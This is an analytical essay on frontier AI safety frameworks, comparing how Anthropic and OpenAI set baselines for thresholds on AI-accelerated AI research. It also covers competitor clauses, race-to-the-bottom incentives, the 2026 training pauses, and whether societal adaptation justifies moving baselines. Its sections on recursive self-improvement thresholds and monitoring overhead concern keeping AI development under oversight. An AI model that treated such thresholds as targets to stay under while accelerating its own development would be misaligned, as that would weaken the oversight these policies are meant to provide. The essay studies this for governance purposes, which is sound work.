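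In version 3.1, that April, Anthropic replaced the years with the pace it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It also required that automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Since then, a model can also cross the threshold regardless of the pace of progress if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

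Anthropic explained in its update log that readers had found the February wording unclear because it could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant doubling the overall rate of progress, which is harder because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic gave no separate reason in the log for changing the baseline. That change was important because researchers can observe how fast models improved between 2018 and 2024, but not how fast they would have improved this year without AI.

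The log lists no changes to this threshold in versions 3.2 and 3.3. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic added another comparison. Progress must now be double both the pace expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace observed without them over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

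| Version | Baseline speed | Condition about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | None in the numerical test |
| 3.0, February 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | A model could produce the speed-up |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Expected pace without significant AI contributions | Automation plausibly responsible for much of it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The faster of that expected pace and the fastest extended pace observed without significant AI contributions | The same |

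Anthropic explained its reason in the changelog, using a case in which progress was constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose research used to advance by 10 points a year and would now advance by only 5 without AI, perhaps because chips have become scarce, but AI keeps it at 10. Under version 3.1, progress is double the expected pace and could cross the threshold. Under version 3.4, it would also have to reach 20, double the older pace. Anthropic argued that if the help from AI continued to offset the slowdown, there would be good reason to expect steady progress. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, but admitted that this had been difficult to define.

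The argument is reasonable as long as the offset lasts. If chips became plentiful again in this example, the pace could jump, and AI would already be doing a large share of the research.

The version 3.4 baseline also combines features of fixed and rolling baselines. The fastest observed pace can rise only while progress still counts as free of significant AI contributions, and after that it stays fixed. Anthropic's policy gives no date for this point, so the company has to judge when it came.

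When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must, for example, obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers it if the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for both of its self-improvement thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Using 2024 keeps more recent models out of the baseline, as 2023 does in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

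OpenAI's High level concerns the productivity of researchers. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shorter time. This implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. That is close to the gap between the releases of o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, although most of it fell in 2025.

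*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this test would come too late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 pace. The essay estimates that the total would reach roughly three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to act, even if "several months" means only six and progress accelerates no further. It also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare releases, or specified how long "several months" is.

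According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set shared capability benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. OpenAI called it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and published its own progress on it. The proposal followed a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. A speed threshold could be based on perplexity, but companies would have to test their models on the same text and in the same way. They would still have to choose a baseline period.

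### Two speeds on Epoch AI's index

The choice of baseline can matter a lot. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the record score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year (15 ÷ 1.9).

GPT-6 Astra came out almost 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 or 17 points higher, depending on which of Epoch AI's two published figures for Astra is used. So recent progress has been about 15 or 16 points a year.

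| Baseline | Pace, in points a year | Pace that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024, doubled | 8 | 16 |
| After April 2024, doubled | 15 | 30 |
| 2024 as a whole, multiplied by five | 13 | 66 |

Progress is roughly twice as fast as the older pace but hardly faster than the newer one. With the older pace as the baseline, a single point in Astra's score determines whether progress reaches the threshold. At 30 points a year, the record would rise as much in 15 months as it did in the more than three years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

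The table's last row applies OpenAI's fivefold test to a weighted average of the two speeds. Recent progress is about a quarter of the 66 points the test requires. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models rather than index points.

Anthropic's old baseline period ended in early 2024, just before the faster pace began. The earlier, slower pace therefore roughly approximates the baseline in versions 2.0 and 3.0, though those versions didn't use this index. Under version 3.4, the threshold depends on when Anthropic thinks AI's contribution became significant. If progress in 2024 and 2025 counts as mainly human, the fastest observed pace is about 15 points a year and the threshold is at least 30. If AI was already contributing significantly by then, those years are excluded and the threshold could be as low as 16.

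The faster pace could plausibly come from a new training method rather than automated research. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and a new method can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research behind it.

### METR's doubling times

The same problem appears in METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates how quickly this length doubles, and the result depends on the starting year.

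| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Doubling time if progress were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times | 98 days |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times | 66 days |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times | 45 days |

A company that used the whole series as its baseline would conclude that progress since 2024 had more than doubled in speed, because 89 days is less than half of 196. With a baseline that starts in 2023, progress since 2024 is about 1.5 times as fast. METR has since lowered some of the recent values, so 89 days may be too short.

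These periods overlap, which hides some of the acceleration. The estimate for the period since 2019 includes the fast progress since 2024, so the pace before 2024 must have been slower than the 196-day estimate. Separate periods would give a clearer comparison, but each would contain fewer models, making the estimates less certain.

### Separating AI's contribution

Even if a company establishes that progress has doubled, it still has to find out how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI's figures show why this is difficult. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026), where an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. In June, agents had still done less work than people.

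This counts effort, which can grow much faster than progress. Suppose agents do half the steps of a research project ten times as fast as people did, and the other half takes as long as before. The project takes 55% of the original time, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents did their half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time. OpenAI's researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

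More computing power makes it harder to attribute faster research to AI agents, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments without an agent's help. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company noted that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agents and more available computing power.

Suppose progress rises from 8 points a year to 16, and that extra chips and staff alone would have raised it to 12. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only a third faster than expected without AI. It would have to reach 24, twice the pace expected without AI, to cross Anthropic's threshold. This result depends on the figure of 12, which can only be estimated because nobody can observe the pace without AI. A company could have some teams work without agents and compare their results, but this would measure the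 teams' productivity, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall rate of progress.

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out such automation was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. Recent scores on Epoch AI's index easily fit this finding if the baseline is 15 points a year. If the baseline is 8 points, they barely fit it, or don't fit it at all. The finding also doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. Under version 3.4, AI could account for half of all progress without crossing the speed threshold if progress from other sources had slowed enough to keep the total pace steady.

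## First movers, followers and race incentives

Safeguards take money and time. A company needs computing power to run its filters and monitoring, and if it holds a model back until they are ready, a rival may release first. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The baseline affects which companies face this expense and delay, so companies have reasons to hurry, to wait, or to judge a rival's model in whatever way suits them.

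### A two-company example

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model would cross a danger threshold if the other did not exist. Adequate safeguards cost 4 units of money. Both companies earn the same from ordinary sales, but the one that releases first also gains b from publicity and early customers.

With a fixed baseline, both models cross the threshold and both companies pay 4. With a rolling baseline, only the first model crosses it. The second adds nothing to the capability already on the market, so its developer pays nothing.

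| Baseline | First company | Second company | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | b − 4 | −4 | b |
| Rolling | b − 4 | 0 | b − 4 |

Going first is always better under the fixed baseline, but under the rolling baseline waiting is better whenever b is below 4. When b is 3, each company is better off by 1 if the other goes first. If each month of delay lowers its payoff by 0.25, a company would accept up to four months of delay to be second. When b is 6, both companies still hurry.

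The harm comes from the second company releasing without safeguards, not from the waiting, which only postpones a risky release. In the earlier variation on the laboratory example, releasing without safeguards would raise the number of successful amateurs from 15 to 40 out of 100.

A more careful rolling rule would compare the new model with what attackers can get from the old one despite its safeguards. The second company would then also have to pay 4, so it would save nothing by waiting. But if the first company released without safeguards, attackers would already have the full capability, and the rule would require nothing of the second company.

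The example may overstate the cost. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that early safeguards can prepare a company for later regulation. If those benefits are worth 1, the net cost is 3, and waiting is better only when b is below 3.

### What a rolling baseline rewards

Under a rolling baseline, a company can also avoid the cost of 4 by splitting a large advance into small releases. If this takes two extra releases that cost 1 each to prepare, the company spends 2 to save 4. Under a fixed baseline, the same plan only delays that cost.

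A company also gains by overestimating the danger of its rival's model. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's unprotected model is as dangerous as its own. Dropping its safeguards saves it 4. If the rival's model is less dangerous, the company's own model causes 20 in harm, of which the company bears only 2 through lawsuits and lost customers. The company's expected gain is 4 − (0.5 × 2) = 3, while the expected result for society as a whole is 4 − (0.5 × 20) = −6. Companies know little about each other's models, so they can overestimate the danger in good faith.

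Courts could change the calculation. Williams and colleagues argue that a company may face greater liability if it recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor, since it can no longer call the harm unforeseeable. If the company had to bear more than 8 of the 20, it would no longer gain by dropping the safeguards.

With more companies, the least careful one can set the standard for all. Suppose five companies each spend 4 units on safeguards until one stops. If the rules let every company match its weakest rival, the other four can stop too. If they do, the industry's spending falls from 20 units to zero. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". They think a single defector could quickly start one unless a government intervened, because the other companies would want to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

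A company can be the first to weaken its safeguards without being reckless. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered models' benefits when deciding how to release those below the Critical level. Williams and colleagues point out that this could lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, which other companies could then cite as a reason to lower their own.

A careless company with a closed model can add safeguards later, and its rivals' obligations would then return. If it releases the model's weights, the baseline changes permanently. A company planning five models at or below that level would save 20 instead of 4. If the baseline for a company includes its own models, the company could reduce its future obligations by publishing the weights of an old model.

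### When only careful companies accept a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline removes these incentives only among the companies that adopt it. Suppose one company protects its model and its rival does not. If attackers can easily switch to the rival's model, 40 of the 100 amateurs still succeed. The careful company has paid 4, and perhaps lost customers, without reducing the risk from these attackers. (Its safeguards still help if some attackers don't know about the other model or can't easily use it.)

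Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, but the total risk depends on all developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

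The situation can resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose that if only one company pays for safeguards, it also loses 3 in business to its rival, and that each unprotected model costs each company 3, for example through a scandal that damages the whole industry. For simplicity, the two companies release their models at the same time, so neither gains b.

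| | B pays for safeguards | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for safeguards** | A: −4, B: −4 | A: −10, B: 0 |
| **A does not pay** | A: 0, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A and B each do better by not paying, whatever the other does, so both end up with −6 although they could have had −4.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doubts that this describes the industry today. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, such a company would ignore the shared damage, so it would prefer the outcome in which neither pays (0) to the one in which both do (−4), and would have no reason to want an agreement.

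Karnofsky also expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, people would dismiss it as alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a company has more influence when it is winning, because the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw. He accepts that a pause by one company might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding commitment.

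His other main argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post. A fixed baseline can thus tempt a company to underrate its own model, much as a rolling one can tempt it to overrate a rival's.

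Karnofsky wants targets that are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But he saw no plausible way to protect a model's weights from state-backed hackers within about two years, except by pausing or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. When Anthropic announced the new policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

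The argument is strongest for protections that no company could build alone, and weaker for those a company could build but would lose ground to its rivals by building. A careful company that drops safeguards to keep up becomes less careful, so the world loses part of what the company was trying to preserve. The case for continuing then depends on how much good its safety research and public influence do. This is hard to measure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a favourable estimate.

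### Competitor clauses from 2023 to 2025

Some frameworks include *competitor clauses*, which let a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. METR suggested such flexibility when it introduced safety frameworks in 2023. It wanted any company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that continuing was no longer safe.

Williams and colleagues trace how the clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI developed.

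| Clause | When the company may relax its safeguards | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and make the case to the US government for regulation |
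| OpenAI, April 2025 | When OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |

Anthropic's first clause would have let it loosen its restrictions as a defence, for example when AI itself could help to stop the reckless actor, and had little to do with competition. Under the second clause, which was in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards once another company had created the danger, because its own marginal contribution to the risk would then be small. This clause also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that later proved wrong.

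OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires confirmation that the rival already has such a model. It also limits the change to the area of capability concerned, so a rival's weak protection against cyberattacks would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the other developer, though that developer's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own. If the rival spends 1 on safeguards and more spending buys more protection, OpenAI must spend more than 1 and can save almost 3.

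Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of certain safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a provision that lets it adjust a model's security if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models.

According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a company to compare its security risks with those of open models. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety risks, which concern how a model behaves and how people use it.

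There is little public evidence that companies have relied on these clauses. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which suggests it had not needed its clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its own clause. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards.

A company can also change its obligations without invoking a clause, by rewriting the framework. Anthropic took this route in 2026.

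### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it promises less on its own and adds stronger protections if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic has not lowered its existing safeguards. The change affects future ones, such as protecting model weights from state-level attackers, which is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

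The new commitments on competitors have three parts. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
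- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. This applies to any model, but Anthropic does not promise to delay a release in order to keep up.

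A promise to match a rival can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A credibly promises to pay for safeguards if and only if B does. B then has to choose between both paying (−4) and neither paying (−6), so it pays. The promise works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It would also fail with the kind of rival Karnofsky describes, which prefers that neither pays.

The second commitment also applies only if *all* relevant competitors are careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it even if four others have excellent safeguards. If Anthropic also lacks a clear lead, neither of the first two commitments requires a delay, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. The least careful company therefore has some influence over the standard.

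The third commitment has no such requirement. Suppose B develops a filter that costs 2 to run, and B would lose another 1 in business if A did without it. If A matches the filter, B avoids that loss, so improving safeguards first becomes less costly. Williams and Freund call the promise a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it. Its main limits are that B has to show its filter works, and that Anthropic judges for itself whether the cost is similar and how much effort counts as significant. Karnofsky describes the competitor commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions more than a robust solution to the coordination problem.

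Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have paused, as it had committed to do, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the competitor clause to proceed, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures, such as regular public reports on risk. They prefer the third because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

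Williams and Freund still worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible warning, while admitting high risk in a published report would attract less attention. Other companies may weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the reason, without adding the new transparency measures. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

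### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the months after the rewrite. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further pauses in internal training and a decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's standards.

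Anthropic followed on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

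These decisions show that a leading company can slow down even when no law or binding commitment requires it. Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, since a leading model typically holds the record on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed. However, the pauses do not refute the collective-action argument. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at around the same time, so neither slowed down while the other kept going, and both could resume when they chose.

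Anthropic promises less on its own than it recommends for everyone, both in its rewritten policy and in its new waiting period. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay that announced the measure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes that responsible companies can create a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds those companies soon take more interest in it. Anthropic's own policy may be an example, since the company says that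 OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one.

Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards. Zvi considers even the best current safeguards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still have some of this influence.

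Laws could change the incentives more than voluntary pauses, because a careless company would not be able to opt out. Amodei proposes legislation that would include audits, limits on how quickly AI may improve itself and measures to control the pace of development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on that pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, encourages companies to embed outside evaluators, which could make a rival's safeguards easier to verify. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can refuse.

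OpenAI may change its competitor clause when it rewrites its framework, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals may soon apply for the first time. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, close to the doubling that Anthropic's threshold for "highly capable" models requires.

### Krueger's moral objection

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the reasoning behind competitor clauses even when a company has measured its marginal risk correctly. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and which then learns that another laboratory is equally careless. In his view, this does not make its own conduct acceptable. People sometimes excuse an action because everyone else is doing it, but he doubts that many would accept that excuse from someone risking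 everyone's lives.

In this example, the second laboratory's marginal risk is also large. One laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting at least one pandemic in a year. Two independent laboratories together have a 21.4% chance, so the second adds 10 percentage points. The moral objection matters most where the marginal risk is close to zero, as when attackers could get the same help from another model. A company that looks only at consequences would say that its restraint then protects nobody. Krueger would answer that companies should be cooperating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that treating marginal risk as a normal standard makes this cooperation harder.

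Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also note that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason this way, since the added risk from one more laboratory may seem relatively low if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, so they don't decide for themselves whether the added risk is acceptable.

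Some defenders of companies such as Anthropic reply that Krueger has misunderstood their case. They claim that one more careful developer not only adds little risk but reduces the total, through its research, its example to rivals and its influence on governments. If they are right, leaving the field would make a catastrophe more likely. A company that relies on this argument needs evidence of the good it does, not just evidence that its rivals are equally dangerous.

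## Whether adaptation makes a pre-AI baseline obsolete

Developers cite adaptation, as well as rival companies, as a reason for moving away from a fixed baseline. People have had several years to get used to capable AI models, so a capability that would have been dangerous in 2021 may do less harm once society has prepared for it.

### The case against the old baseline

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. Adaptation means avoiding harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. For example, if criminals use AI to write phishing emails, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train staff to recognise suspicious messages, and put false documents on its servers to mislead anyone who breaks in. Refusals and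 access limits don't count as adaptation, because they change what a model will do or who can use it.

Societies often adapt to new dangers. Bernardi and colleagues cite the United Kingdom, where pedestrian road collisions and the number of smokers both rose and later fell.

Defenders can also use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend looking at the balance between attack and defence in each domain instead of attackers' capabilities alone. They note that Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws. A comparison of today's attackers with those of 2023 leaves out such improvements in defence.

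The Frontier Model Forum points out that some changes in threats have nothing to do with AI. The same is true of some changes in defences. For example, a hospital that replaces its oldest computers becomes harder to attack, whatever models the attackers have.

Finally, no decision can restore the conditions of 2021, because the models already exist and the cost of matching them keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually to individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think rules based on relative performance may stay workable for longer.

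### A model of attack and defence

Two quantities make the argument more precise. Let A be the number of attacks a year that would succeed if nobody defended against them, and let D be the share of those attacks that defences stop. Then

successful attacks = A × (1 − D)

An uplift trial provides evidence only about A. Its participants do not have to get past the police or a company's security team, so changes in defences outside the laboratory would not affect their scores.

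Suppose 100 amateurs attempt an attack each year and do as well as the amateurs in the laboratory example. Then A was 10 with 2023 tools and is 40 with the new model. Suppose also that defences stopped 20% of these attacks in 2023. The table compares that year with two possible versions of the present.

| | 2023 | Today, if defences kept up | Today, if defences lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 40 |
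| Uplift over 2023 | – | 30 | 30 |
| D | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Successful attacks | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The uplift is 30 in both versions. When the number of attacks (A) quadruples, the share that get through has to fall from 80% to 20% to keep the number of successful attacks the same. If defences kept up, no more attacks succeed than in 2023. If they lagged, three times as many succeed, even though defenders stop twice the share of attacks that they used to.

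Now write A₀ and D₀ for the values in 2023, and A₁ and D₁ for today's. The change in successful attacks is

(A₁ − A₀)(1 − D₀) − A₁(D₁ − D₀)

The first product, (A₁ − A₀)(1 − D₀), is the harm that the uplift would do against the defences of 2023, which is 24 attacks. The second product, A₁(D₁ − D₀), is subtracted from the first and is the harm that better defences prevent, which is 24 attacks if defences kept up and 8 if they lagged. A developer that reports only uplift leaves out this reduction. Dismissing the uplift because society has adapted assumes, without measuring D, that the reduction is large enough to cancel the harm from the uplift.

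The improvement in D must also be in the same domain as the increase in A, because better email filters don't stop someone from growing a virus. Within a domain, several modest defences can combine into a strong one. If a country deters 30% of attempts, blocks 30% of the rest, and repairs 30% of the damage from those that succeed, about 34% of the original harm remains (0.7³).

### Fixed tolerance and fixed technology

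A developer can keep the tolerated level of risk fixed, for example at 12 successful attacks a year, or keep the comparison technology fixed, for example by allowing at most 20 more successes than with the tools of 2023. If D has risen to 80%, only 8 attacks succeed, so the new model meets the first limit, but its uplift of 30 exceeds the second. If D has risen only to 40%, the model exceeds both limits.

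Adaptation therefore weakens the case for a fixed comparison technology much more than the case for a fixed tolerance. Suppose society tolerates 12 successful attacks a year and defences stop a share D of attempted attacks. The number of attempts can then be at most 12 ÷ (1 − D), which is 15 when D is 20%, 20 when D is 40%, and 60 when D is 80%. Better defences allow for more capable models without raising the limit on harm.

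A developer can keep the 2023 baseline and still account for this. The fixed test compares total risk today with total risk in the baseline year, and total risk depends on D as well as A. In the example, the increase since 2023 is zero if defences kept up and 16 attacks if they lagged. The comparison is misleading only when a developer uses uplift as a substitute for risk while D is changing.

Society may also decide to tolerate more risk, as the Forum acknowledges. People might do so as they benefit more from AI. But a developer that moves its baseline forward because "the world has changed" can obscure whether harm has been reduced or people have accepted more of it.

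The Forum's two-stage process already allows for D. Developers first check whether a model has a dangerous capability, which concerns A. They then judge whether deployment would be acceptable, and the Forum lists "societal resilience" among the factors they consider. A developer could keep 2023 as the baseline for capability and still credit better defences when deciding whether to release the model.

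### How long society has to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Better forecasts can start the buffer earlier, and limited restrictions on access can delay its end.

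Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government tracking progress towards the most advanced AI can concentrate on the few largest systems. But a model that could help a novice make smallpox would remain dangerous even after other models surpassed it, and building a model that matched it would get cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She concludes that trying to restrict such a capability indefinitely would fail and threaten people's freedom.

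Toner's argument counts against permanent restrictions but not against measuring models from a fixed baseline. She praises uplift trials because they provide early warning, and in 2025 she judged that the adaptation buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. A developer that used only a rolling baseline might never give that warning.

Suppose trials show a year in advance that the best closed models will be able to break into hospital networks. Open-weight models would follow four to seven months later, by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, giving hospitals 16 to 19 months in total. If hospitals need 24 months to replace their vulnerable systems, attackers would have the capability for five to eight months before the defences are ready.

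Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or that the necessary changes may be too difficult. She wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. They argue that restrictions would therefore gain little time and that governments should invest in defences instead. But such a short gap also makes it less likely that the defences will be ready in time.

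### The evidence in cybersecurity

Software is the best evidence that defenders can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. In the model's terms, D rose along with A. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

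Language models now find software flaws too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Mythos found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old ones in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic gave the model to selected technology companies through Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before similar capabilities spread to less responsible developers.

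The head start may have been short. The R Street Institute reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved comparable results within weeks using older open-weight models. Their results may overstate how capable those models were, because finding a flaw is easier for someone who already knows roughly where to look. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has since used Kimi K3, a more recent open-weight model, to find new flaws.

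Many defenders had no access to Mythos. An article in Lawfare cites reports that the White House stalled the model's rollout to more firms. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that Mythos could quickly make existing defences insufficient, but argues that the restrictions on access are excessive and will probably harm security in the long run.

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. Saxe used to lead AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company. He adds that attackers have had AI capable of deceiving people for a few years and have not revolutionised their operations with it. This is some evidence that defences have held, but it could also mean that criminals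 have been slow to change methods that already worked.

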